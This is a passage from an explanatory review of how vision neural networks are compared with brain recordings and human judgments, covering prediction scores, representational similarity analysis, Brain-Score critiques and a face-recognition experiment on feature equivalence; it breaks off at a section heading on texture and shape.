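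Ceilings also differ between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 vision models with recordings from the IT of two macaques. Both animals saw the same 22,248 images, but the median ceiling was 0.71 for one and 0.83 for the other. Without a correction, every model would tend to look more brain-like in the macaque with the cleaner recordings.

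### Representational similarity analysis

The other main procedure does not match units to neurons at all. It compares which pictures each system treats as alike. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used it on 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, as follows:

1. Record the pattern of activity that each picture produces in the brain area.
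2. For every pair of pictures, calculate how different the two patterns are. With 62 pictures there are 62 × 61 / 2 = 1,891 pairs.
3. Do the same for a layer of the network.
4. Correlate the two lists of 1,891 numbers.

A simple measure of the difference between the patterns a for pictures i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(aᵢ, aⱼ)

and the score is the correlation between the brain's D and the network's D over all pairs. Storrs and colleagues used a more elaborate distance for the brain data that allows for noise in the voxels, but the logic is the same.

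With three invented pictures the two lists might be:

| Pair | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Horse and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These correlate at 0.95 because both systems put the animals close together and the car far away. But the systems differ in which animal they place closer to the car, so correlating the ranks instead gives only 0.5. A real study has far more pairs, so one swap matters much less, but the score still depends on the choice of statistic.

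In its plain form, this analysis involves no fitting, which makes it stricter than regression in one respect. Storrs and colleagues imagine two networks that have learned the same detectors for oriented edges. One has about equal numbers for each orientation, while in the other, through a quirk of training, most units detect a single orientation. Regression can reweight the units, so both networks might predict V1 equally well. Without reweighting, they differ in which pictures they represent as similar, so at most one can match the brain closely. Whether that should count against the other depends on whether one wants to know which features a network has or how many of its units detect each one.

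### The first results

Most later work builds on a 2014 regression result from Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in which the top layer of their network explained about half of the explainable variance in monkey IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons better than one trained directly on the neural recordings. This attracted so much attention because nobody had adjusted the network's internal weights to fit a brain, so the likeness had to come from the architecture, the images and the task.

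Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte came to a similar conclusion in the same year using representational similarity analysis and human fMRI. *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) treats the two papers as the starting point of the field, though it criticises such procedures for replacing a philosophical question about perception with a technocratic one. In 2015, Güçlü and van Gerven found in human fMRI data that early layers best predicted early visual areas and later layers best predicted later ones. They described this as a gradient in complexity along the ventral stream.

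Brain-Score turned the comparison into a public ranking in 2018. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the neural data behind it. Monkeys saw 2,560 images for 100 milliseconds each while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Each image showed one object pasted onto an unrelated natural background. The score for each area is the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses across its sites, generally using whichever layer of the network predicts best. The overall score at that time was the mean of the scores for V4, IT, behaviour and response timing.

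*Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original Brain-Score study compared 69 networks. Networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to have higher Brain-Scores. But this relation did not hold among networks that got 70% or more of the photographs right.

These results are good evidence for a weak version of premise 2. Networks trained to categorise images contain information that linearly predicts activity in the ventral stream better than earlier models did. A stronger version, that the highest-scoring networks work most like the brain, would require the scores to distinguish between networks that work differently.

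### What training and fitting contribute

Storrs and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI data from 24 people, both before and after the networks had learned to classify ImageNet. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million weights. Each network was tested with and without fitting, which meant reweighting the main components of the activity in each layer and then the layers themselves. To guard against overfitting, they evaluated the fitted networks on images and people not used for fitting.

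Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human inferior temporal cortex (IT) than untrained ones. Reweighting their features to fit brain data improved the match by a further 124%. So the networks had learned many useful features, but in the wrong proportions. After training and reweighting, all nine networks predicted IT equally well, although the least accurate made about four times as many errors on ImageNet as the most accurate.

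Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared features matter more than their differences. They identify the shared features as a deep one-way hierarchy of spatially restricted filters, which are nearly the same features that Fukushima took from Hubel and Wiesel. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore less independent than they look, since engineers may have built in part of the measured similarity. That can't explain all of it, because vision transformers also predict brain activity, and they do not confine each unit to a small patch of the image in this way.

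The tie might also reflect a weak test. Sixty-two images, twenty of them human faces, may be too few to expose differences between nine good models. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether far more data would solve the problem, using human judgments instead of brain recordings. In their task, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million such judgments, then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers with a realistic amount of inconsistency. For each set of artificial answers, they fitted all 20 networks again from scratch and compared them. The correct winner was the network that had produced the answers.

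The true model won less than 80% of the time, even with millions of trials. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure is informative, but its errors systematically favoured some networks over others. The true model was also always among the candidates, an advantage researchers don't have when they rank networks against a real brain. Neural recordings have a different kind of noise, so the 80% figure does not apply to them directly, but there is no obvious reason why flexible fitting should be more reliable with them.

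### Recognition accuracy and likeness to the brain

Early Brain-Score results suggested that networks become more brain-like as they get better at recognition, but later results mostly don't support this. If the trend held, the likeness would probably be a consequence of solving the task.

Nonaka and colleagues measured whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the visual areas, which a score for a single area doesn't show. They predicted each unit's activity from fMRI responses in each of five regions, from V1 to a group of higher visual areas, and noted which region predicted it best. The brain hierarchy score is the rank correlation between the units' layer numbers and the positions of their best regions. They also computed a score in the other direction, predicting voxels from units, and averaged the two.

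Across 29 networks, the score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.73. AlexNet, an old and simple network that classifies 57% of the photographs correctly, scored 0.42, while ResNet-152-v2, which classifies 78% correctly, scored 0.14. Nonaka and colleagues also predicted one person's brain responses from another's, which gave a score of 0.59, so AlexNet was not far from the practical maximum.

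They suggest a plausible cause, which is that many of the more accurate networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers unchanged. Units that resemble V1 can then turn up late in the network, and the neat order disappears. Regression onto one area at a time would miss this difference in how the networks organise their processing, because the method only requires the right information to be present in some layer. However, the fMRI data came from just three people, and the score rewards a simple sequence of areas, although the cortex also has shortcuts.

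Linsley and colleagues argue more broadly that progress in AI has stopped producing better models of vision. On the Brain-Score data, the best prediction of IT rose with accuracy until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet and explained roughly half the neural variance, then declined. They found a similar reversal with a second set of IT recordings and hundreds of networks from a public library, 111 of which recognised objects about as well as people do. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperformed people, matched IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

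They argue that the decline occurred because the more accurate networks learned visual strategies that primates do not use, such as relying on a watermark in the corner of a photograph. The decline alone does not prove this, because a network might also predict IT less well if it represents the same features in proportions that suit the regression less. But a third comparison supports their explanation, since the parts of an image that matter to the most accurate networks have also drifted away from the parts that matter to people. They also found that training a network to attend to the parts people use improved its match to IT, which suggests that the strategies are related to the scores.

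*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence* seems to point the other way. Its researchers, mostly at Meta, trained from scratch versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They varied one factor at a time because most studies compare trained networks that differ in many ways at once. They compared the models with fMRI from eight people and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four others. Training raised the average correlation across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Larger models scored higher, from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. The type of training image also mattered, and the highest scores came from the largest models trained on the most photographs of the kind people take, rather than satellite or microscope images.

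Regions further from V1 also tended to be best predicted by later layers, with a correlation of 0.38.

These results are compatible with the decline that Linsley and colleagues report. Linsley and colleagues compare networks of many designs with monkey IT alone, while the DINOv3 experiment compares models from one family with the human cortex. In that experiment, the gains from size are small and mostly in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, with little change in V1 and V2. A larger model of the same design can predict more of the human cortex while the field as a whole moves away from the best models of IT. The DINOv3 experiment also establishes more firmly than earlier work that experience affects how well a model predicts brain responses, since models with the same architecture score differently after different training. However, an untrained model already had a third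 of the final average correlation.

### Predicting the network from the brain

When regression is used to predict brain responses from a network layer, units unrelated to the brain don't lower the layer's score, because the regression can give them a weight of zero. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 20 of which carry all the information in IT, while the other 80 respond to features that don't affect IT. The layer would predict IT perfectly, even though IT could predict only 20 of the layer's units.

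In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the usual regression and used recorded neurons in macaque IT to predict the units of a network. They found that networks predict neurons much better than neurons predict networks, whereas predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions. They distinguish "common" units, which IT can predict and which are relevant to behaviour, from "unique" units, which lack this match.

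Electrodes reach only a small sample of the neurons in IT, whereas a researcher can read every unit in a layer. The neurons could therefore fail to predict a unit because the relevant cells were not in the sample. Muzellec and Kar treat the mismatch as real mainly because predictions between monkeys are symmetric. This symmetry is a good control for the general method, but it doesn't show that the gap between brain and network would stay the same with a larger sample of neurons.

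The asymmetry also depends on how the network learns. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks without labels and added a penalty that controls how the activity in one layer spreads over different dimensions. By concentrating the activity in fewer dimensions, they raised the share of unit variance that 168 IT sites could predict from 12% to 29%. To combine the forward score F and the reverse score R they used

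2FR / (F + R)

which is low whenever either score is low. It rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the accompanying loss in forward prediction as modest, but if one puts their rounded averages into the formula, F comes out at about 33% after the change and at 44% or more before it, so the loss was probably substantial.

It is also unclear whether these networks became more like the brain or only simpler. Activity that varies in fewer ways is easier to predict from almost anything. Kostousov and colleagues report that the number of dimensions fell as the reverse score rose. They present their result as a way to study the asymmetry, not as proof that they have removed its cause.

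The reverse direction is more relevant to Rabiza's argument. Explaining a network means accounting for all the units that affect its answers, including those without a counterpart in IT. A network can have many such unmatched units and still get a high forward score.

### Changing the score while the answers stay the same

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) show in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that a network's Brain-Score can change a good deal while its architecture, training task and data stay the same. People usually treat the score as fixed by those three things.

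Many combinations of small weight changes leave a large network's outputs almost unaffected. Their method finds such combinations, takes a small step along one of them, briefly retrains the network to restore its original outputs, and repeats. At each step it can favour changes that raise or lower how well the network's features predict recordings from IT. The researchers then calculated the official score separately, using 168 IT sites, 3,200 images, a regression that compresses the features into 25 components, and a noise ceiling of 0.82.

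Researchers started with a vision transformer of 86 million weights, the top model on the neural leaderboard. Steering moved its inferior temporal cortex (IT) score between 0.618 and 0.719, a range of about 0.10. The scores of seven different architectures, run through the same procedure, spanned only 0.074. Steering moved a smaller transformer, the lowest scorer of the seven, from 0.546 to 0.627. Throughout, the networks gave the same top answer as before steering on at least 94% of images.

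The figure of 0.10 overstates the effect because it was measured on the same images and recording sites that guided the steering. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. That is still large enough to undermine a ranking in which neighbouring networks differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, so the effect was specific to IT.

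Ordinary training does not search for weights in this way, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it leads networks to a fairly narrow region of possible weights. In another experiment, they changed a network's weights by only 1.3%, which reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%. Yet its internal representations became less similar to the original's than those of any separately trained network in the comparison. If such different solutions exist so close together, they argue, the similarity between trained networks may come from the training algorithm rather than the task.

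This counts against a simple form of the contravariance principle, on which a hard task has few good solutions, but it does not refute the principle altogether. When Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to distinguish more classes, the share of weight changes that did not affect the outputs shrank, as the principle would predict. That share remained large, however, even for the smallest network on the hardest task they tried.

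### Proposed repairs

One problem with all these scores is that nobody has agreed on what counts as enough. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using other brains as the standard. Choose a measure M of how different two sets of responses are, and calculate two collections of distances:

- between brains: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j
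- between the model and the brains: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every animal i

The model passes if the two collections are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances are not systematically larger. If it models a whole organism, its behaviour must pass as well.

On common benchmarks for monkey IT and human fMRI, Feather and colleagues report that the best models predict brain responses about 90% as well as one individual's brain predicts another's. A network can explain only half of the repeatable variance in IT and still come close to this standard, because another monkey's brain would not explain all of it either. They conclude that these benchmarks leave little room for improvement and that the field needs harder ones. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, however, the best models still predict responses much less well than another monkey's brain does.

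A model could pass this test just because the experiment was small. Many monkey experiments involve two or three animals, which gives very few distances between brains, and a statistical test with so little data will rarely detect a difference. The outcome also depends on M, which Feather and colleagues leave to the researcher, though they recommend the strictest measure that suits the question. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's, then allowing only those functions between model and brain, in both directions. A network would then no longer benefit from more flexibility than one brain needs to match another.

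In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) still predicted brain responses, but they replaced the single accuracy score with a profile. A brain area's response to a picture is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, and responses to many pictures vary reliably in only a few directions. To find these directions, they split repeated scans of the same pictures into two halves and predicted each half from the other. They then weighted each direction by how consistently it reappeared.

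They then predicted the area's responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and checked how much of each direction the predictions covered. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the predictions, the coverage is

‖Qᵀu‖²

which is 1 if the predictions include that direction fully and 0 if they miss it. Two sources can have the same average accuracy when one of them covers several directions moderately well and the other covers the main one very well and neglects the rest.

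The data came from eight people who had all seen the same 515 photographs. Other people's brains covered 96% of the leading direction and, as a weighted average, 87% of the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues then found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained one, with the same architecture but random weights, predicted a brain area to within 0.01 of the same accuracy. In 23 of these cases, the two networks' profiles differed by more than the profiles of two equally accurate human brains usually do, and in 21 of those 23 the trained network covered more. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed these differences.

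This is the most direct evidence so far that a prediction score can miss a difference that matters, and the study also provides a way to detect such differences. But Nakamura and colleagues have so far tested only the areas from V1 to V4, and premise 2 depends more on the later areas that support categorisation. They also do not interpret the individual directions, so a profile can show that a network lacks something human brains have in common, but not which features of the photographs the brains were responding to.

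## Three degrees of equivalence, and the face experiment

To find out which features of a picture a brain or a network responds to, a researcher has to change one feature while keeping the others constant, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. Schyns, Snoek and Daube (2022) start from this problem. The claim that a network categorises images as a brain does could mean any of three things, and they propose a separate benchmark for each.

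### Responses, features and algorithms

The first degree is response equivalence, in which two systems give the same behavioural or brain responses to the same stimuli. Researchers usually test this degree, and the prediction scores in the previous section measure it. The caption to the article's main figure, which Medical Xpress reproduced, calls the photographs in such tests an experimental "black box" because nobody controlled the features of the solid faces, bodies and scenes in them.

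The second degree is feature equivalence: the two systems also use the same stimulus features to produce those responses. Testing it requires a stimulus model, which is a program that generates images from settings the researcher controls, such as the width of a nose. The researcher shows the generated images to a person and a network and sorts the results into four parts:

- Responses that the person and the network share and that the settings explain. These are the evidence for feature equivalence.
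- Human responses that the settings explain but the network fails to predict.
- Network predictions that the settings explain but that differ from the person's responses.
- Agreement between person and network that the settings do not explain. This suggests that both systems use something the program doesn't control, and that the researcher should try a different stimulus model.

The third degree, algorithmic equivalence, means that the two systems also process the shared features by the same steps. To test for it, researchers compare the computations in the brain's successive stages with those in the network's layers as both turn the same features into the same responses. Schyns, Snoek and Daube call this the ultimate goal. One practical reason to pursue it, Schyns says in the University of Glasgow's press release, is that researchers who understood how brains recognise things could transfer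 that knowledge to networks used for facial recognition.

Each degree includes the one before it, so a researcher has to know what each system is processing before it makes sense to ask where, when or how. Suppose a researcher finds that a brain area and a network layer both discard most of the information in a picture of a horse at about the same stage. If the brain kept the outline of the horse and the network kept the grass, the similar timing means little because the two systems are processing different things.

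"Algorithmic equivalence" is a stricter term in the 2022 scheme than in ordinary use. Two systems might both compare a picture with stored templates and choose the closest, but have different templates. An engineer could reasonably call that the same algorithm, but under the scheme the pair fails at the second degree because the features differ.

Which features people use depends on the observer as well as the task. Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* that a car expert might remember the new Beetle by its characteristic shape, while a casual observer remembers something more general, and both would recognise it. So even two people can fail the test of feature equivalence when compared with each other. If a network uses different features from one person, it is unlike people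 in general only if it differs from that person more than people differ from one another.

### A horse with a watermark

Two systems can pass the first test completely and fail the second. For example, *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* cites Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) for a network that recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on the horse photographs in an image collection.

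Two hypothetical systems classify two photographs of horses, both with a watermark, and two of dogs, both without. One system outputs 1 for a horse's shape and 0 for a dog's. The other outputs 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if there isn't. Both answer "horse" when the output is 1, so they agree on all four pictures.

They also agree about which pictures are alike. The dissimilarity of two pictures is the difference between their outputs, and the first three rows of this table cover all six pairs of the original pictures:

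| Pair of pictures | Shape reader | Watermark reader |
|---|---|---|
| The two marked horses | 0 | 0 |
| The two dogs | 0 | 0 |
| A marked horse and a dog (4 pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| The unmarked horse and a marked horse (2 pairs) | 0 | 1 |
| The unmarked horse and a dog (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 |

Over those six pairs the dissimilarities correlate at exactly 1, so representational similarity analysis would give the systems a perfect score. But given a horse without a watermark, the shape reader classifies it as a horse and the watermark reader classifies it as a dog. Their dissimilarities also differ for all four pairs that include the new image, and the correlation over all ten pairs falls to 0.17.

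The drop is this large only because the set is so small. With 50 marked horses, 50 dogs and one unmarked horse, the correlation would still be 0.96. Most researchers would be delighted with that score, even though the two systems have only their answers in common. A large collection of photographs can therefore hide the difference unless it contains many exceptions or the researcher looks for them.

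The problem is practical as well as logical. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out that researchers often call high-scoring networks good models of biological vision, even though networks fail to explain the results of most psychology experiments on vision. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues add in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the method has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons between primates and deep networks.

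An experimenter can separate the two features by showing horses and dogs with and without watermarks, with all four combinations equally common. The two systems would then agree on half the pictures, as expected by chance. Photographs rarely come in such balanced sets, so the second degree needs a stimulus model.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shopkeeper and a cash register both add up prices, but they have different parts and may follow different steps.

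*Grounding deep neural network predictions* places the question of features at Marr's computational level, because a task determines what information a system has to look for. Algorithmic equivalence then belongs to his algorithmic level. The match is approximate, because Marr treated representation as part of the algorithmic level, so features could also go there. Response equivalence doesn't correspond to any level, because explanations at every level have to account for responses.

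Chen and colleagues apply Marr's levels differently, treating the prediction of brain activity as an evaluation at the implementation level on the grounds that a network's layers nearly correspond to the brain's hierarchy. This overstates what a prediction score shows. The watermark reader would predict activity in any brain area that distinguished these horses from these dogs, even if neither its physical parts nor its steps resembled that area's.

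### The face experiment

A year before the article on the three degrees, Christoph Daube, Tian Xu and colleagues, including Schyns, tried to establish feature equivalence for one task, recognising familiar faces. They report the experiment in *Grounding deep neural network predictions*.

Their stimulus model was a generator of realistic faces, built from three-dimensional scans of 357 people. It describes the shape of a face by the positions of 4,735 points, and its texture by the colours of the surface. Both have two components:

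face = average for a given sex, age and ethnicity + individual identity

Changing the average while keeping the identity can show the same person at eighty, or produce a sibling of the opposite sex. Changing the identity while keeping the average produces a different person of the same sex, age and ethnicity.

Daube and colleagues used this generator to make pictures of 2,004 people, of whom 2,000 were randomly generated and four were real colleagues at the University of Glasgow. Each person appeared at three ages, with seven expressions, from nine viewing angles and in nine kinds of lighting, for a total of 2,004 × 3 × 7 × 9 × 9, or about 3.4 million images.

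They used the images to train five networks. All five had the same encoder, the series of layers that turns an image into a short list of numbers, but each had a different training goal:

- The triplet network learned to give similar numbers to images of the same person and different numbers to images of different people.
- The identity classifier learned to say which of the 2,004 people was in the image.
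- The multiple classifier learned to do this and also to classify sex, age, expression, viewing angle and the other settings.
- The autoencoder learned to compress an image into 512 numbers and rebuild it from them.
- The view-invariant autoencoder learned to rebuild the face as seen from the front, whatever the angle in the original image.

For comparison, Daube and colleagues added principal component analysis of the pixels, keeping the first 512 components. This old statistical method finds the main ways in which pixel values vary together across many images, then describes any image by how far it varies in each of those ways. It learns nothing about people or viewing angles.

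The fourteen participants had all worked at the same institute as the four colleagues for at least six months. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces that matched one colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, chose the face most like their memory of that colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 1,800 trials for each colleague, 7,200 in all, over several days.

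Daube's team then ran the same faces through the networks. For each pairing of participant and colleague, they fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from a network's short list of numbers, and tested it on blocks of 200 trials left out of the fitting. They fitted similar regressions using the pixel components and using the generator's settings for shape and texture.

### Mutual information and redundancy

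To score the predictions, Daube and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. In the watermark example, let X be the shape reader's answer and Y the watermark reader's. With marked horses and unmarked dogs in equal numbers, "horse, horse" and "dog, dog" each have a probability of ½, and each answer on its own also has a probability of ½. The sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, so either answer fully determines the other. In the balanced set all four combinations have a probability of ¼. Every logarithm is then log₂ 1, which is 0, and neither system's answer carries any information about the other's.

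The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, and the ordinary autoencoder was nearly as good. Both did about as well as the generator's true shape settings. The triplet network and the two classifiers did clearly worse, though the multiple classifier came closer to the autoencoders than the networks with simpler training goals did. Texture settings could not predict the ratings, so participants seem to have judged likeness in this task by shape.

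The pixel components predicted what people would say about the faces almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder did, even though the pixel method had learned nothing about faces as three-dimensional objects. This makes it harder to credit deep learning with the result.

Mutual information can't show whether a network predicts the ratings for the same reason that shape does. For this Daube and colleagues measured redundancy, the information that two sources both give about a third variable. Here the sources were a network's prediction and the prediction from the shape settings, and the third variable was the participant's rating. In simplified form:

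I(rating; network) = redundancy + what only the network gives

I(rating; shape) = redundancy + what only shape gives

The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its information overlapped with the information from shape. Adding the shape settings to an autoencoder's numbers did not improve the prediction, so the autoencoder already contained whatever shape could contribute. This overlap corresponds to the first of the four parts in the 2022 benchmark, which covers the responses that the person and the network share and that the settings explain.

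Redundancy is informative here only because the generator varied the faces at random. In the original set of horses and dogs, the shape and the watermark each give the same 1 bit of information about a person's answer, so the redundancy is at its maximum even though the person never looks at the watermark. In the balanced set, the watermark gives no information about the answer, so the redundancy is 0.

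Participants also differed consistently from one another. The best models predicted a participant's ratings better than another participant's ratings did, presumably because each participant remembered the colleagues a little differently. Each participant therefore needed a separate regression.

### Reverse correlation

The scores suggest that people and autoencoders both use shape, but a face contains many shapes. Reverse correlation identifies which ones matter by varying the stimulus at random and relating those variations to the responses.

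Schyns and colleagues explain the method with an experiment. Participants are told that half of the images they will see contain a hidden face, but all the images are pure black-and-white noise. Sometimes the random dots slightly resemble what a participant expects a face to look like, which makes the participant a little more likely to answer "face".

Suppose one pixel is white in 52% of the images that a participant calls a face and in 48% of the rest. Over enough trials, that small difference suggests that the participant expects a face to be bright there. A pixel that doesn't affect the participant's answer will be white about equally often in both groups. The researcher does this calculation for every pixel and combines the results into a picture of the participant's idea of a face.

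Using noise of this kind requires very few assumptions about what people have in mind. However, the features of a real face are clusters of many pixels, which independent random dots almost never produce, so a realistic reconstruction would take an impossible number of trials. Randomly generated faces solve this problem. The noise images that Schyns and colleagues describe had 1,376 separate pixels, while the face generator represents identity with 355 components for shape and 355 for texture, and every combination of them looks like a face. But the result can only contain features that the generator can produce, which Schyns and colleagues accept as a fair criticism.

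In the face experiment the calculation was a regression for each coordinate of each of the 4,735 points:

position = b₀ + b₁ × rating

If a participant rates faces as more like a colleague when the tip of the nose is further forward, b₁ is positive for that coordinate. Together, the slopes describe how the participant remembers the colleague. Schyns et al. give the example of "Mary", who has a thinner nose and a more pouty mouth than average. A typical participant's reconstructed memory of her had both features.

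Daube and colleagues applied the same procedure to the networks. On each trial, they used the regression fitted to a network to select the face with the highest predicted rating, and replaced the participant's ratings with the predicted ones. They amplified the resulting slopes to the point where the system responded most strongly, and compared the faces this produced.

The faces produced by the view-invariant autoencoder differed least from the participants' own reconstructions, though those from the ordinary autoencoder correlated with them about as strongly. The pixel components produced larger errors than any of the networks. Among the networks, the view-invariant autoencoder also came closest to the scans of the colleagues' real faces, but the participants' memories were more accurate.

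### New angles, ages and sexes

Until then, participants had judged only faces seen from the front. For the last test, Daube's team changed the colleagues' faces in ways that were absent from the data used to fit the regressions. They turned the head 30 degrees to either side, aged the face to eighty, or changed its sex, and kept an unchanged frontal view for comparison. Half the faces exaggerated features that the earlier participants had remembered faithfully, and half exaggerated the rest of the face.

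Twelve new participants saw each face for half a second and said which colleague, or which colleague's parent or sibling, it showed. They could also answer "other". Daube and colleagues compared how accurate people and models were on each face. Both people and the view-invariant autoencoder did better when the exaggerated features were the ones the first group had remembered.

| Change to the face | Best match to people among the models that work from images |
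|---|---|
| None (frontal view) | View-invariant autoencoder, slightly ahead of the ordinary one |
| Head turned 30 degrees, either way | View-invariant autoencoder, clearly ahead |
| Aged to eighty | Pixel components, slightly ahead of the view-invariant autoencoder |
| Opposite sex | View-invariant autoencoder |

The shape settings matched people even better than either autoencoder did on turned heads, but that comparison is unfair because the settings describe the head itself and stay the same when it turns, whereas a network has to work from the changed image.

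The pixel components had come close to the best networks on frontal faces but did badly on turned heads. Turning a head moves nearly every feature to a different pixel, so a pixel-based description changes even though the person is the same. The turned heads serve the same purpose as the horse without a watermark. The pixel components and the autoencoders looked nearly equivalent in the original test, and only new images showed how differently they represent a face.

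### How much the experiment establishes

The experiment is good evidence that a network and a person can give similar answers because of the same features, and that researchers can check this. It establishes feature equivalence only partly, because Daube and colleagues linked the network to each participant through regressions fitted to that participant's ratings. Both the reconstructed faces and the answers to the new faces depended on these regressions. A face that they attribute to the view-invariant autoencoder therefore comes from both the autoencoder and a set of weights that encode one participant's judgments. They tried to obtain predictions without any fitting but didn't succeed.

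In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the wrong model could win a comparison. They traced this mainly to how fitting changes which pictures a network treats as alike, and also to how many dimensions the fitted features effectively use. In the face experiment, the regression used only 64 numbers from the triplet network but 512 from each of the others, so the training goal may not fully explain the triplet network's poor result.

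One analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't use human behaviour. Daube and colleagues tried to recover the positions of the 4,735 points directly from each network's numbers. Recovery was most accurate from the autoencoders and least accurate from the triplet network. This supports the claim that the autoencoders contain more information about face shape, although the pixel components were about as good.

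The study is also narrow. It covers one task, with four familiar faces and fourteen young adults at one institute, and every face came from the same generator that produced the networks' training images. Recognising a colleague differs from sorting animals into horses and dogs because all faces belong to one category and have the same parts in the same arrangement. Nobody recorded brain activity, so the results link the networks' features to human behaviour but don't locate them in the ventral stream. Daube and colleagues leave the algorithm to later research and note that the winning network lacks feedback, eye movements and the division into two hemispheres.

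The experiment therefore supports part of premise 2 for one kind of categorisation. It does not establish the third degree of equivalence, because a person and an autoencoder could both use nose width but process it in completely different ways.

### Later work

The Glasgow researchers restated the case for stimulus models in a two-page letter, *Stimulus models test hypotheses in brains and DNNs* (Schyns, Snoek and Daube, 2023). Researchers can also use the approach without a neural network. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes how to combine a detailed three-dimensional face generator with reverse correlation to find the facial features that make a person look trustworthy.

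The most relevant new evidence, from a different group, suggests that the autoencoder's advantage is less general than it seemed. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. They did not fit the networks to human judgments, except to choose the best layer. Their 864 participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

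Half of the sets of faces were random samples, and the other half contained "controversial" pairs, which Guo and colleagues had optimised to make the networks disagree. An unmarked horse would be controversial for the shape reader and the watermark reader. The six networks did not differ significantly on random synthetic faces seen from the front, much like those in the Glasgow experiment, but they differed clearly on controversial pairs.

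Three networks did best overall, with no significant difference between them. One had learned to identify people in real photographs, another to classify ordinary objects, and the third to do inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced an image. The two autoencoders did well in some conditions but not overall. The one trained on synthetic faces came last on controversial frontal faces, while the one trained on photographs was among the best on synthetic faces, including those with turned heads.

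This partly contradicts the ranking of training goals in the Glasgow experiment, where autoencoders beat identity classifiers. The training images may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained on real photographs usually matched people better than networks trained with the same goal on synthetic faces, often even when the test faces were synthetic. All five Glasgow networks learned from synthetic faces, so the identity classifiers might have done better with photographs.

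The two experiments also differ in their tasks and networks. Guo and colleagues asked participants about pairs of faces they could see, whereas the Glasgow participants compared faces with their memory of a colleague. None of the six later networks had learned to rebuild a frontal view. The success of the inverse rendering network agrees with the Glasgow finding in one respect, since the network has to separate the shape of a face from the angle of view. But it did particularly well on faces from the generator that had supplied its training images, so familiarity may explain some of its success.

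Guo and colleagues also found that the layer that best matched people's judgements depended on the faces shown. It was a middle layer for synthetic faces seen from the front, and a late layer for photorealistic faces in the two networks that did well on them. No single layer of these networks therefore corresponds to whatever people use to judge how alike two faces are. All six networks fell well short of the noise ceiling.

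## Where people and networks rely on different features

Daube and colleagues used a program to draw faces, so they could vary each feature deliberately. No program can do this for everything that people photograph, so researchers who test feature equivalence on natural images usually alter real photographs or build new images from them. Much of the evidence that people and networks rely on different features comes from three kinds of image.

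| Kind of image | What it shows | What people do | What networks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin | Nearly always go by the shape | Standard ImageNet networks mostly go by the texture |
| Adversarial example | A photograph with tiny, carefully calculated changes | Notice nothing | Change their answer |
| Model metamer | An image, often like noise, that produces the same activity in a network layer as a photograph | Often cannot say what it is | Treat it like the photograph |

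### Texture and shape

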